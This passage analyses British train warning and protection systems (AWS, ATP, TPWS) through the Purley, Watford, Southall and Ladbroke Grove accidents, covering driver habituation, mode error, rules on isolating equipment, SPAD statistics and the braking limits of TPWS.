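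This pattern, called probability matching, is a poor strategy when each choice is a guess. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the example of someone predicting which of two lights will come on, when green comes on 70% of the time. Someone who always says green is right 70% of the time, but someone who says green on 70% of the trials is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

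In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, most participants either answered nearly all alarms or ignored nearly all of them, though the average response rates looked much like matching. The 56 students decided whether to send each container back for rework or let it pass, and earned money for correct decisions. The average response rate rose with the share of true alarms, from about 16% when one alarm in ten was true to nearly 100% when seven or nine in ten were. But 35 of the 56 students answered at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. Among the 35 students for whom half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. When people cannot check an alarm and most alarms are false, ignoring them all produces the most correct decisions.

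Drivers, by contrast, can check the horn by looking at the signal. In the second experiment, people could check each alarm against other data, which took time, and they were far less likely to ignore alarms. Making the check more laborious did not change this, but giving people more to do at the same time did. A driver who can see the signal and has nothing else to attend to should therefore cope well with a long run of unimportant horns, but one who is also watching for people on the track or talking to the guard may not.

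In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) asked people to spot hazards in dashcam videos. Warning sounds made people faster when every warning was true, but the benefit disappeared when some were false, even for a group whose warnings were true four times out of five. Song and Wolfe suggest that people may have habituated to the sounds and ignored them. They add that the task may have been too easy to leave room for improvement, and that some earlier simulator studies found a benefit from unreliable warnings.

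None of these experiments has an equivalent of the AWS button. A student who ignores an alarm does nothing, and the experimenter records that. If a train driver does nothing, the emergency brakes come on, so drivers press the button almost every time, whatever they think of the horn. A tendency to ignore the horn would show only in whether they then look at the signal and brake. In one of the twenty situations, a driver cancels horns at a confusing set of temporary speed limits just to keep the brakes off. A count of cancelled horns from a data recorder would therefore look like perfect compliance even if drivers were ignoring the warnings.

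### Habituation, mode error or inattention

When a driver cancels a horn and passes a red signal, investigators have three possible explanations. The horn may have lost its effect through repetition, which psychologists call habituation. The driver may have made a mode error. Or the driver may have been inattentive because of tiredness, boredom or a private worry unrelated to AWS.

Habituation, mode error and inattention predict different patterns of mistakes. If habituation is to blame, errors should be most common on routes with the most horns and among drivers who have heard the most of them. Mode errors should cluster where warnings overlap or change their meaning, and alert drivers should make them too. Inattentive drivers should also make mistakes that involve no horn, such as running past a station.

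The laboratory work supports habituation, as do the accounts of drivers who blamed the number of warnings for their automatic presses, but two findings count against a strong version of it. The eye-tracking study described earlier found that the horn often drew drivers' eyes to the signal, so it still worked as an alarm for people who had heard it thousands of times. In a study that Rad and colleagues summarise, more experienced drivers took considerably longer to respond to the horn, possibly because they had learned to check the signal before pressing. They may also have been slower because they were older, but habituation alone would make them quicker.

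Mode error has the most detailed support, though that support comes largely from researchers who were asked to find out whether extended AWS confused drivers. Their method also favours it, because drivers can describe an occasion when they were confused but can hardly describe one they never noticed. McLeod and colleagues marked monotony as a factor in only one of the twenty situations and the quantity of warnings in three, which may reflect what drivers remember more than what endangers them. They said the method might be better at explaining past incidents than at predicting new ones. An explanation that fits nearly any incident after the event needs independent evidence, such as the sighting problems at Ladbroke Grove.

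McLeod and colleagues hoped their method would help investigators avoid "simplistic conclusions such as 'driver inattention'". Their concern was reasonable, because investigators who blame inattention tend to stop before asking about the signals. But drivers' attention does lapse, and Rad and colleagues note that a mentally tired driver may still be awake enough to press a button, because reflex movements take little mental effort.

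Inattention cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the horn is meant to rouse inattentive drivers. If a driver hears it, presses the button and stays inattentive, the most likely reason is that the driver has heard it too often when little action was needed. So habituation and inattention probably work together in cases like Purley, where the driver seems to have done nothing between the warnings and the red signal. Mode error is the better explanation where the driver did something that would have been sensible in a different situation, such as slowing for a speed limit and then speeding up again. Either explanation could fit Watford.

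The remedies also differ. Removing horns that never call for action should reduce habituation and would remove some of the ambiguity. Rad and colleagues list two other ideas from the research, a different sound for each kind of warning and a different button to acknowledge each one. Both would help with mode errors, and separate buttons would also make it harder to acknowledge a warning by habit.

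An experimental version of the equipment, the Pro-Active Automatic Warning System, in effect required the driver to report the signal's colour. In their companion paper, McLeod and colleagues say that an occasional message that needs an answer can often stop people's watchfulness from fading. Drivers have to answer the ordinary AWS warning too, but always with the same button press. Asking for the colour would catch a driver who pressed by habit. To catch one who had misread the signal, the equipment would also have to detect the actual colour, and the standard magnets distinguish only green from everything else.

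## Switching the warning off: how the Southall train came to run without AWS

At Southall, a driver had isolated the AWS in the train's leading cab, so different sounds or buttons would have made no difference. Isolation means switching off the AWS or another protection system on a train, so that it can neither warn nor brake. Cancelling a horn removes only that warning, and the next magnet sets off the horn as usual, whereas isolation removes every warning until somebody switches the equipment back on.

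Isolating AWS silences the bell for a clear signal as well as the horn for a warning. When AWS is working, silence after a magnet is unusual, and an alert driver may wonder why. In an isolated cab, the driver hears nothing at a green signal or a red one, and after a few miles the silence seems normal.

Cancelling and isolating also differ in who knows about them. A driver cancels in under a second and may not remember doing it. Isolating is deliberate, the driver is supposed to report it, and it lasts beyond the driver's shift. At Southall, several people knew the equipment was off, and someone other than the driver in the cab had made the decision. Research on habit and attention therefore explains little here, and the more useful evidence is what the operating company did once it knew.

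### Why trains have an isolation switch

If the AWS button stops working, even an attentive driver cannot acknowledge a warning. The horn keeps sounding, and the brakes come on and stay on. Engineers would class this as a right-side failure, since a stationary train is safe.

A train stopped by an AWS fault cannot stay where it is, because it blocks the line and its passengers may be miles from a station. The railway therefore gives drivers a switch that isolates the equipment and releases the brakes. Once a driver has used it, the train has no AWS protection, so the fail-safe design works only until someone needs to move the train.

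A high-speed train like the one at Southall has a power car at each end, each with its own cab and AWS. Only the AWS in the leading cab protects the train. A power car with isolated AWS does no harm while it is at the back, but it leaves the train without AWS protection when the train sets off in the other direction.

### From Oxford to Southall

The public inquiry into the crash, led by Professor John Uff, reported in 2000. It found that the trouble began the evening before the crash, when power car 43173 was at Oxford. The AWS reset switch behind the driver's button was contaminated, so the driver could not cancel the horn. The brakes came on, and the driver isolated the AWS because nothing else would release them.

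Overnight, depot staff tested the equipment and found no fault. Dirty electrical contacts often give this result because they may work on one press and fail on the next. If, for illustration, the switch failed on one press in ten, a technician who tried it five times would have a 59% chance of seeing it work every time. A driver had already met the fault in service, so passing the test was weak evidence that it had gone, and the cautious course would have been to replace the switch anyway.

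On the morning of 19 September the trouble came back at Paddington, and a driver isolated the AWS again. This made no difference on the journey west to Swansea, because the other power car was in front. It would matter on the return, when 43173 would lead for about 190 miles at up to 125 mph.

The operator, Great Western Trains, had the whole outward journey to prevent this. Its control room, which could rearrange trains and crews, received two calls about the isolated equipment but acted on neither. The simplest remedy was to turn the train at Swansea, where lines outside the station form a triangle. Running round the triangle, reversing twice, would have turned the train so that the power car with working AWS led it to London. This would have taken some time and required a gap between other trains, but it needed no spare parts or second train.

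Nobody turned the train around. Soon after the crash, The Independent reported that the log book showed the AWS as isolated when the driver took over at Cardiff, with the train already on its way to London. He could have refused to take it, but that would have stranded the passengers, and the place where the train could easily have been turned was about 45 miles back. Early that afternoon, the train passed a double yellow signal and then a single yellow near Southall without an AWS warning.

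### "Without causing delay or cancellation"

If a train's AWS failed during a journey, the railway's rules required staff to take the train out of service "without causing delay or cancellation". People in the industry interpreted those words in opposite ways.

On the strict reading, the train has to come out of service, and the phrase describes how staff should do it. They should choose the first place where another train can take over or where they can turn this one. On the permissive reading, the phrase is a condition. The train stays in service until staff can withdraw it without delaying or cancelling a service, which may not be until the end of the day.

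The wording allows both readings, and the practical situation favours the permissive one. On a busy railway almost any withdrawal delays somebody, so a controller told to withdraw a train without causing delay usually has to choose between withdrawing it and avoiding delay. Delays led at once to complaints and to the payments that operators made for late running after privatisation. Running without AWS does harm only if a driver also misses a signal, which is very unlikely on any one journey, so a controller who kept the train running would almost always seem to have made the right choice.

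The permissive reading was also supported by the argument that AWS was only an aid, and that drivers had to obey signals without it, just as they had for decades on much of the network before any such equipment was installed. Higher speeds weaken this argument. British trains began running at 125 mph in regular service only in 1976, when AWS had been spreading for about twenty years, and a driver at that speed has far less time to recover from a missed signal than the driver of a 1950s express.

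*The Independent*'s sources described an intermediate procedure, in which a train normally continued to its destination and should then come out of service. At Southall, the effect of this procedure depended on which destination counted. The second isolation took place at Paddington, before the train left for Swansea, so Swansea was the first destination and the train should not have carried passengers back with 43173 leading. To the driver who joined at Cardiff, the destination was Paddington. If each new driver or journey resets the destination, the procedure no longer limits a train to finishing one trip, and the train can stay in service all day.

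### Earlier rules

British Railways had once been stricter, at least on paper. A 1978 requirement barred trains and locomotives fitted with AWS from entering service with the equipment isolated, according to the Ministry of Transport's report on a 1980 accident to a train from Waterloo to Portsmouth Harbour. On the Southern Region, however, the rule covered only locomotives. Most of the Southern's passenger trains were multiple units (sets of coaches with their own motors and cabs), so the rule did not apply to most of its traffic. The region was probably treated differently because it had been slow to adopt AWS.

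From 1 April 1979, the region's South Western Division applied the rule to its multiple units in four phases. From 2 March 1980, units based in the division could enter service only with the isolating cock sealed in the operating position. A driver who found the cock unsealed and in the isolated position had to turn it back and report this to a supervisor.

A seal is cheap and works rather well. A driver can still isolate AWS in an emergency, but the broken seal is evidence that the next driver can see at a glance. The instruction to turn the cock back makes sense where someone has left equipment off for no good reason. It does not help with a fault like the one on 43173, where switching the AWS on again would have brought back the horn and the brakes.

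The 1978 requirement applied to trains entering service, while the rule that caused confusion in 1997 dealt with trains that developed a fault once they were running. Neither clearly covered power car 43173, which left the depot with equipment that had passed a test but whose AWS failed again at Paddington before the day's run to Swansea. A manager following the spirit of the 1978 requirement would have treated Paddington as the place where the train entered service and kept it there, or at least made sure that 43173 did not lead the train.

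The question came up again after two trains collided head-on on a single-track line near Cowden, in Kent, in October 1994, killing five people. One of the trains had passed a red signal. In its report on the accident, the Health & Safety Executive, which also investigated Watford, covered under separate headings whether the AWS was isolated and how staff reported isolations.

Controllers cannot deal with a fault that nobody reports, but the calls about 43173 suggest that reporting it was not enough. The control room had the information and the means to act, but its staff worked under a rule that many people took to permit doing nothing.

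### Why running on could seem safe

If running on with AWS isolated was normal procedure, as The Independent's sources said, the people doing it had little reason to think it dangerous. If, to use invented figures, an operator's drivers isolated the equipment 100 times a year, controllers let every train run on, and one such run in 10,000 ended in a serious accident, the operator would have about a 1% chance of a serious accident each year.

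Controllers who let 1,000 trains run on without AWS over ten years would have about a 90% chance of seeing no accident, and each safe arrival would make the next decision seem more routine.

Even a full count of the operator's isolations would not show how many passengers travelled behind a driver without AWS. Some isolations probably lasted for one short run to a depot, and others may have lasted all day. Since a power car leads on only about half its journeys, many isolations would have mattered on one trip and not on the next. Working out the number of passengers affected would also require the length of each isolation and the direction of each train.

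The same reasoning applies to the two calls on 19 September. If trains with isolated AWS normally ran on, the control room's inaction was ordinary practice, and the Southall train could have run as it did without a careless controller. Considered alone, the inaction resembles an individual lapse that a manager might deal with by disciplining someone.

### The other system, working and switched off

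The train carried a second protection system, Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which could have prevented the crash even if the driver had done nothing. Equipment on the track sends information about the signals and the line ahead to a computer on the train, which continuously calculates how fast the train can go and still stop in time. If the driver exceeds that speed, ATP gives a warning and then applies the brakes.

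This calculation reverses the earlier one for stopping distances. The table assumes steady braking at 0.9 metres per second per second on level track. A real system would use the train's own braking performance and the gradient, and leave a margin.

| Distance to the red signal | Highest speed from which the train can stop |
|---|---|
| 1,735 m | 125 mph |
| 1,000 m | 95 mph |
| 500 m | 67 mph |
| 250 m | 47 mph |
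| 100 m | 30 mph |

On the approach to Southall, the red signal was about two kilometres beyond the double yellow. On these figures, ATP would have let a train at 125 mph pass the double yellow, then intervened within the next few hundred metres. By the single yellow, it would have limited the train to about 95 mph. The driver could not have cancelled the intervention by pressing a button, as he could with an AWS warning.

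ATP was on the train because of a collision near Clapham Junction in December 1988 that killed 35 people. The inquiry recommended that British Rail fit ATP across the network, and British Rail tried it on two routes, one of them the Great Western main line. In the mid-1990s the government accepted advice that fitting it everywhere would cost too much for the number of lives it was likely to save. The Great Western equipment remained as a pilot scheme, without the pressure a national programme would have brought.

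In the days after the crash, accounts differed on why Automatic Train Protection (ATP) was off. An official of Aslef, the drivers' union, told The Independent that it was off because it was "in such a state of disrepair". The company said it did not know whether the system had been on. Other industry sources told the paper that ATP had proved unreliable when engineers added it to existing trains, and that it would not be fully used until the unions accepted a single driver in the cab above 110 mph.

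The inquiry found that the ATP on this train was working. It was off because the driver on 19 September was not qualified to use it, and the arrangements allowed him to drive without it. Drivers needed training in ATP and had to keep that training up to date, but the operator did not make sure that trains fitted with it had qualified drivers. The system's poor reputation probably contributed indirectly, because managers have little reason to roster drivers around equipment that staff regard as an unreliable experiment, and drivers who seldom use it lose the skill.

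The arrangements treated AWS and ATP separately, so nobody considered them together. It was normal to leave ATP off on a train with AWS, and to run with AWS isolated whether or not the train had ATP. With AWS isolated, ATP was more valuable on that journey than on almost any other, and a controller who had considered both might have looked for a driver who could use ATP.

### How the inquiry ranked the causes

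The inquiry ranked the driver's failure to respond to the two warning signals first among the causes. It then cited the failures that had left him without AWS: maintenance staff had not found and repaired the fault, the operator had not responded adequately to the isolation, and the rules of Railtrack, which then owned the track and signals, had not prevented a high-speed train from running normally with AWS isolated. The inquiry also criticised the operator for not managing its trains and drivers so that ATP was in use.

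This order makes sense if the question is what made the train pass the signal, since the line was properly signalled and the driver had two clear visual warnings. The order changes if the question is which single change would most surely have prevented the crash. ATP then comes first, because it did not depend on the driver at all. AWS comes lower, because the drivers at Purley and Watford almost certainly got two AWS horn warnings, cancelled both, and still passed a red signal. Working AWS would have given the Southall driver a good chance of noticing his mistake, but he might still have missed it.

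The criminal courts also struggled to assign responsibility. Great Western Trains pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence in 1999 and was fined £1.5 million, then a record for such a case. A manslaughter charge against the company failed because English law at the time required prosecutors to identify a senior individual whose own gross negligence amounted to the crime, and there was no such person. Some drivers had isolated the equipment and reported it, depot staff had tested it, and controllers had left a train running as they usually did.

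Uff's inquiry recommended that a train with isolated AWS should come out of service unless other adequate protection was available. This removes the wording that had caused the trouble, which allowed delay as a reason for keeping the train in service. Under the recommendation, a controller who wants to keep the train running has to show what else would protect it.

How much the recommendation achieves depends on what counts as adequate. A working ATP system with a qualified driver clearly does, but the case for a lower speed limit is weaker. On the figures in the table, a train held to 95 mph could still stop at the Southall red if its driver missed the double yellow and braked at the single yellow, but not if the driver missed both, as happened there. A second person in the cab would help only if they were watching the signals and ready to speak up. Turning the train at Swansea would have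 fully met the recommendation, but the train would have left late.

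## Whether drivers depended on the warning they cancelled

The Southall driver cancelled no AWS warnings because none sounded. Listing Southall beside Purley as an example of thoughtless cancelling is therefore a mistake.

The crash may still be evidence about how the horn affected drivers. Some psychologists told the public inquiry that drivers who had heard the horn for years came to depend on it to tell them when to look up. If they were right, a driver whose equipment was switched off was worse off than a driver in the early 1950s, before most lines had any warning system.

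### The approach to the red signal

The driver had taken over at Cardiff, about 145 miles from Paddington. When he reached Southall, about nine miles short of Paddington, he had driven some 135 miles with neither horn nor bell.

If the double yellow met British Rail's minimum for visibility, he could see it for at least seven seconds before he reached it. He reached the single yellow about 18 seconds later. A single lapse covering both signals therefore had to last at least 25 seconds, and longer if he could see the double yellow from further back. He could also have missed both signals by looking away for about seven seconds before each one, even if he watched the line properly for the 11 seconds in between.

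He was alone in the cab, so nobody else saw what he was doing. According to press accounts, he told police he had been putting things in his bag, which could easily take 25 seconds or involve several short looks down. A driver facing forward can also miss a signal. McLeod and colleagues mention "looking-without-seeing", a term from research on inattentive driving, and speculate about why train drivers might be prone to it. People walking or driving a car steer by the way the scene streams past them. A train driver sees the same strong visual flow but does not steer, and judges speed largely from the speedometer and knowledge of the route. McLeod and colleagues wondered whether this contributes to driving without attention, and knew of nobody who had investigated it.

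The driver braked when he saw the red signal. If he was seven seconds away when he saw it and braked at once, at the firm rate assumed earlier, the train would still have been travelling at about 110 mph when it passed the signal.

The cab had one other device to check that the driver was alert. He held down a pedal, and about every 55 seconds a sound prompted him to lift his foot and press again. If he did not respond, the brakes came on. The device guarded against a driver collapsing or falling deeply asleep, but it had no connection with the signals. At 125 mph a train covers about three kilometres in 55 seconds. The double yellow first came into view about 2.4 km before the red, so the train could cover the whole approach between two prompts.

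If the prompts bore no relation to when his attention lapsed, a 25-second lapse had about a 45% chance of including one. A sleeping driver would have had about a 55% chance of meeting no prompt and so triggering no automatic braking. A driver who was awake but distracted would almost certainly have answered any prompt. The absence of automatic braking is therefore only weak evidence that he was awake, because it was less than twice as likely if he was awake as if he was asleep.

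Working AWS would have had a much better chance of interrupting him. Its first horn would have started a little over two seconds before the double yellow and its second about 18 seconds later, so a single long lapse would have had to last through both.

### The argument in four premises

That comparison shows only that a horn would probably have helped. The claim that drivers depended on it needs more:

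1. Over years of driving, a driver hears a horn at nearly every signal that is not green.
2. The driver learns to look up when the horn sounds, and makes less effort to look at the right moment unprompted.
3. If the horn disappears, the driver keeps the old habits of looking, and so misses more signals than a driver who never had a horn.
4. Isolating the AWS at Southall removed the horn, and nothing took its place.

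Few dispute that drivers heard many horns or that the Southall cab was silent. The case depends on what drivers learned from the horn and whether they could unlearn it quickly.

The best evidence that drivers look up when the horn sounds is the eye-tracking study by Merat and others. McLeod and colleagues note that mathematical models of attention had predicted its result. They also describe how drivers divide their visual attention among sources of information, often without being aware of it, and use their knowledge of the route to judge when each source is likely to matter. On this view, experienced drivers use the horn as part of a routine for judging when it is safe to look away.

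Trust would strengthen the routine. McLeod and colleagues summarise research in which people watch what a machine does, come to regard it as dependable, and gradually put less effort into checking it. A driver who had heard the horn at every yellow for ten years would have good reason to look down at the timetable until it sounded.

None of this establishes that drivers look less reliably without the horn. Merat and others tracked drivers only while their AWS was working. At 125 mph the horn starts just over two seconds before the train reaches the signal, and a driver who was looking elsewhere might have been about to look up anyway. That driver would count in the study as someone whose attention the horn attracted, even if the horn only made the glance a second earlier. Testing for dependence would require switching the warning off, ideally in a simulator, and comparing drivers who had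 used AWS for years with drivers who had not.

A driver whose AWS is isolated also knows that the horn will not sound. The Southall driver could read in the log book that the AWS was off, and a conscientious driver might respond by watching more carefully. This probably works for a while, but research on watch-keeping suggests that it is hard to sustain when little happens. His long run from Cardiff is ambiguous evidence of whether he depended on the horn. He had evidently managed without it until Southall, but most signals on a fast main line would have been green, and missing a green signal does no harm, so he may have had few real tests before then.

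### The experts' disagreement

Psychologists who gave evidence to the inquiry disagreed about whether drivers become dependent on AWS. John Groeger and Neville Moray supported the argument that they do, while Livingston and Porter thought it overstated. The inquiry declined to base its findings on behavioural theory, but it found that the lack of a working AWS had contributed to the crash.

The figures below are invented to make these positions easier to compare. They give the number of warning signals that three kinds of driver might miss.

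| Driver | Signals missed per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Has AWS, and it is working | 1 |
| Has never had AWS | 5 |
| Has had AWS for years, and it is off | 8 |

In this example, isolating the equipment raises the driver's misses from one to eight. Most of the increase, from one to five, comes from losing a useful warning. Only the rise from five to eight is dependence, the amount by which the driver does worse for having had the warning before. Someone who thought dependence was overstated might put the last figure at five or six instead of eight, and still believe that running without AWS was dangerous.

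The inquiry's finding depends only on the comparison between the first and last rows. If a horn would probably have made the driver look up, its absence contributed to the crash, whatever he had learned over his career. The inquiry therefore did not need to settle the experts' dispute. It also had a practical reason to avoid it, since a strong theory of dependence would have shifted some of the responsibility from the driver to the system that had trained him, and the inquiry ranked his failure to respond to the signals as the first cause.

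Later research has strengthened Groeger and Moray's case, but they took part in it themselves. Groeger worked on the eye-tracking study, and Moray co-wrote McLeod's paper on train drivers' performance. The eye-tracking result contradicted what witnesses had told the inquiry about where drivers look, so the study was a real test of opinion at the time. A similar result would be stronger evidence if it came from researchers who had doubted the theory, or if it were obtained with the horn switched off.

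### What the 99% figure shows

About 99% of signals passed at danger (SPADs) in this period happened with AWS working. This makes AWS look almost useless, because if the horn prevented drivers from missing signals, one might expect most SPADs to happen on trains without it.

But nearly all trains ran with AWS working. If 99.6% of running was with AWS working, and AWS made no difference, then about 99.6% of SPADs would happen with it working. The statistic is therefore uninformative without the share of trains that ran with AWS isolated.

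Great Western Trains had 83 isolations among 87 power cars over 260 days, which gives a rough estimate of how often AWS was isolated. If each isolation lasted one day, AWS was isolated on 83 of the fleet's 87 × 260 = 22,620 power-car days, or about 0.37%. If isolated trains accounted for 1% of SPADs, they had about 1 ÷ 0.37 = 2.7 times their expected share. So a 1% share, which may seem to show that AWS is useless, is higher than it would be if AWS were useless.

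Even if a train with isolated AWS were ten times as likely to pass a red signal, about 96% of SPADs would still happen with the equipment working, so that percentage would barely reflect the greater danger.

The estimate of 2.7 depends heavily on the one-day assumption.

| Average length of an isolation | Share of power-car days | SPAD rate on isolated trains, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
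| 6 hours | 0.09% | 10.9 times |
| 1 day | 0.37% | 2.7 times |
| 2 days | 0.73% | 1.4 times |
| 5 days | 1.83% | 0.5 times |

If isolations lasted about 2.7 days, isolated trains would have had exactly their share of SPADs. If they lasted longer, isolated trains would have had fewer than their share, which would suggest either that drivers without the horn took more care or that the comparison is flawed. The two isolations on the Southall power car each lasted less than a day. If those were typical, the higher multiples are more realistic. But operators that tolerated isolated trains might also have left some faults for days.

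The calculation also assumes that a power car with its AWS isolated led its train as often as any other. If controllers sometimes put that car at the back, drivers spent less time without AWS than the table implies, and the danger per journey without it was greater.

A more serious weakness is that the 1% is a national figure, while the isolations come from one company, Great Western, whose high-speed trains ran long distances on a line with many AWS magnets. Other operators had older commuter trains, different maintenance and different routes, and may have isolated the equipment more often or less. The multiple would be one if 1% of running nationally was with isolated equipment, and five if it was 0.2%. The 1% might also include trains or lines that never had AWS, in which case isolated trains had fewer SPADs than the calculation assumes.

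The 1% probably also rests on few incidents. Britain had roughly 600 SPADs a year in the later 1990s, so 1% of one year's total is about six. An underlying average anywhere from two to 13 could produce six incidents by chance. On the one-day assumption, that range runs from no extra danger to about six times the normal rate.

Counting all SPADs together probably hides some of the effect, however, because most are short overruns, which a horn at the earlier yellow would do little to prevent. Suppose that nine in ten SPADs on trains with working AWS are short overruns, and that isolating the equipment leaves their rate unchanged. For the overall rate to rise 2.7 times, the remaining tenth, where the driver had missed the warnings, would have to become 18 times as common. The one-in-ten share is invented, but it shows how a modest rise in the total could hide a much larger rise in the SPADs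 most likely to end as Southall did.

Judging by these numbers, running without AWS was probably more dangerous, but nobody could calculate from them by how much. They do not support Groeger and Moray over Livingston and Porter, because the multiple combines the effect of losing the warning with the effect of any dependence on it.

The 99% figure shows that a working AWS often failed to prevent SPADs, but it cannot show how often AWS succeeded, because the count excludes drivers who heard the horn, looked up and stopped at the red signal.

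### An aid or a vital system

How seriously railway staff took running without the horn depended partly on what they thought AWS was for. Some treated it as an aid to a driver who was wholly responsible for obeying signals. Others thought trains could no longer run safely at high speed without it.

The design fits neither description perfectly. The magnets give a warning if the electricity fails, a precaution engineers take with equipment that safety depends on. But the isolation switch lets a train carry on without the warning system, as it could if an aid such as a windscreen wiper failed on a dry day.

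People who called AWS an aid relied on the record of drivers who had never had the horn. Those drivers belong in the middle row of the invented table, while the Southall driver belongs in the last. Many of the earlier drivers also worked on steam engines with a fireman, who could look out for signals too. And their record was not reassuring, as the crashes at Harrow and Lewisham showed.

There were good reasons not to call the system vital. If every isolation stopped the train, passengers would be stranded and drivers might hesitate to report a fault. Telling drivers that they could not run safely without the horn might also encourage the dependence that Groeger and Moray described. RSSB's handbook avoids this by telling drivers that AWS does not relieve them of the duty to observe signals.

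That is a sensible instruction for drivers, but it is little help in deciding what controllers should do. A driver can be fully responsible for seeing a yellow signal and still be more likely to see it when a horn sounds. Controllers should take that difference into account when they decide whether a train may run. The argument for treating AWS as vital at 125 mph does not need proof that drivers depend on it, because the horn helps and the consequences of missing a signal at that speed are so severe.

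### Cancelling by habit and still depending

It may seem contradictory to argue that drivers both ignored the horn and depended on it, since a horn they cancelled without thinking would seem to have done little for them.

But pressing the button and looking at the signal are separate responses, and the horn can prompt both. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a driver approaches 1,000 yellow signals. On 800 approaches, the driver is already looking at the signal when the horn sounds. On 199, the horn makes the driver look up. On the last one, the driver presses the button and never looks. The driver might press the button equally quickly and automatically on all 1,000 approaches.

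A researcher tracking the driver's eyes might conclude that the horn was indispensable, because it prompted the driver to look up on 199 approaches. An accident investigator would see only the last approach, where the driver missed the signal, and might conclude that the horn had become meaningless. If someone isolated the equipment, the driver would have to look up unprompted on those 199 approaches. The driver would probably do so on most of them, but missing even one in 20 would mean about ten missed signals instead of one.

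Research on alarms suggests why the two habits might develop together. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is how readily people act when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is how far they feel free to attend to something else while it is silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, and missed dangers mainly weaken reliance. AWS is designed to give a warning when it fails, so drivers heard many horns that required no action but very rarely passed a yellow signal without one. That experience would teach them to take each horn less seriously and to trust the silence between horns.

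This would also explain why some drivers in the AWS survey knew that they could not always trust a warning, while others were apparently content to look elsewhere until one sounded. Drivers could doubt that a particular horn meant danger and still be confident that a horn would sound if there were danger. That confidence is dangerous when the equipment is isolated, because no horn will sound.

Drivers may also depend on a cab warning to tell them what lies ahead, and this can go wrong even when the equipment is working. Stanton and Walker (2011), in *Exploring the psychological factors involved in the Ladbroke Grove rail accident*, identified two errors that could explain that crash. The driver may have forgotten that an earlier signal was at caution, or he may have linked a cab warning to the wrong thing outside. In the second case, he would have been relying on a correctly working horn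 to interpret the line ahead.

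## Braking the driver cannot cancel: the Train Protection and Warning System

A driver can stop AWS from applying the brakes by cancelling its horn, but the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that passes a red signal, or approaches one too fast, even if the driver has correctly cancelled every horn.

AWS checks whether the driver responds, while TPWS checks the train's position and speed. TPWS also acts much later. The AWS horn sounds at yellow signals, when the train still has its full stopping distance ahead, but TPWS brakes the train only in the last few hundred metres before a red signal or at the signal itself. Most of the limits of TPWS come from braking this late.

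### Loops and a timer

TPWS uses pairs of wire loops fixed between the rails, which transmit radio tones only while the signal is red. An aerial under the train picks up the tones. The first loop in each pair arms the equipment on the train, and the second triggers it.

One pair, the overspeed sensor, lies on the approach to the signal. The railway industry's Train Protection Strategy Group, in *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), puts it normally between 15 and 450 metres before the signal, with 6 to 36 metres between the loops. The arming loop starts a timer on the train. If the train reaches the trigger loop before the timer runs out, the emergency brakes come on. The speed above which this happens is called the set speed:

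set speed = distance between the loops ÷ timer setting

On passenger trains the timer runs for 0.974 seconds. Where trains run faster than 100 mph, the set speed is 46 mph, or 20.6 metres per second, so the loops have to be about 20 metres apart (20.6 × 0.974). A passenger train at 60 mph covers 20 metres in 0.75 seconds, before the timer runs out, so the brakes come on. At 40 mph it takes 1.12 seconds, so the timer has already run out and the train carries on.

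Freight trains need longer to stop, so their timer runs for 1.218 seconds. The same loops therefore brake a freight train travelling above about 37 mph, and engineers do not have to lay a second set.

A train that crosses the sensor at 40 mph can still run past the red signal if its driver does not brake. The signal therefore has a second pair of loops, called the train stop. These loops lie end to end, so the aerial briefly detects both tones together, and the brakes come on whatever the train's speed. When a signaller has authorised a driver to pass a red signal, the driver presses an override button. This disables the train stop for 20 seconds on a passenger train or 60 seconds on a freight train, or until the train has passed the signal.

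After either device has acted, the brakes stay on for about a minute. The driver has to press the same button that cancels the AWS horn, but this acknowledges the braking without shortening it. Some drivers created a separate problem by then driving on without finding out why the train had stopped. In August 2006, TPWS stopped a freight train 35 metres past a red signal at Purley, and RAIB (2007) recommended that the operator teach its drivers the correct procedure after a TPWS stop.

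### How fast a train TPWS can stop

According to Rail Engineer's *TPWS a retrospective*, the designers counted a passenger train as approaching too fast if it would have to brake at more than 6% of gravity, about 0.59 metres per second per second, to stop at the red signal. A train braking at that rate from 46 mph needs about 360 metres to stop, so a sensor set at 46 mph belongs about that far before the signal.

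They also assumed that the emergency brakes would slow the train at 12% of gravity, and that the train could use the overlap, the stretch of clear track beyond the signal, to stop. The overlap is usually at least 183 metres long.

These assumptions give the highest speed at which the system works. A train at 75 mph covers about 60 metres in the roughly two seconds its brakes take to build up, which leaves about 300 metres to the signal and 183 metres beyond it. Braking at 12% of gravity will just stop the train within those 483 metres, and 75 mph is the limit the Train Protection Strategy Group gives.

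At the riskiest signals on faster lines, engineers added another overspeed sensor, typically 750 metres before the signal. For this arrangement, called TPWS+, the same calculation gives a limit of about 101 mph, close to the published figures of 100 to 105 mph.

The table extends the calculation to other speeds. It shows how fast a train would still be going at the end of a 183-metre overlap if its driver did nothing. The last column is for trains that brake at only 9% of gravity, as some on the faster lines do.

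| Speed on approach | Basic TPWS, 12% brakes | TPWS+, 12% brakes | Basic TPWS, 9% brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph | stops | stops | stops |
| 75 mph | stops | stops | 37 mph |
| 100 mph | 66 mph | stops | 76 mph |
| 125 mph | 100 mph | 73 mph | 107 mph |

The figures for the fastest trains are slightly too favourable, because a train at 125 mph travels further while its brakes build up. Even on these figures, basic TPWS slows a 125 mph train by only about 25 mph before it reaches the point where it might hit something.

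### Earlier crashes with TPWS added

Of the collisions at Purley, Watford, Southall and Ladbroke Grove, basic TPWS would clearly have prevented only Ladbroke Grove. The Thames Trains driver there passed signal SN109 at about 40 mph. If a TPWS train stop had applied the brakes at the signal, the train would have halted about 136 metres beyond it at a deceleration of 12% of gravity, and within a normal overlap even at 9%.

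At the other three, the driver had missed or misjudged the yellow signals but braked on the approach to the red. The Watford driver already had the brakes fully on 416 metres before the signal, so a sensor 360 metres out would have triggered brakes that were already on. The Southall driver probably braked even earlier if he saw the red from seven seconds away.

At Purley, the red signal came into view from 293 metres away. A sensor at 360 metres would have started the braking 67 metres sooner. Based on the stopping distance that British Rail's engineer gave for that type of train, this would have cut its speed at the junction from 55 mph to about 51 mph.

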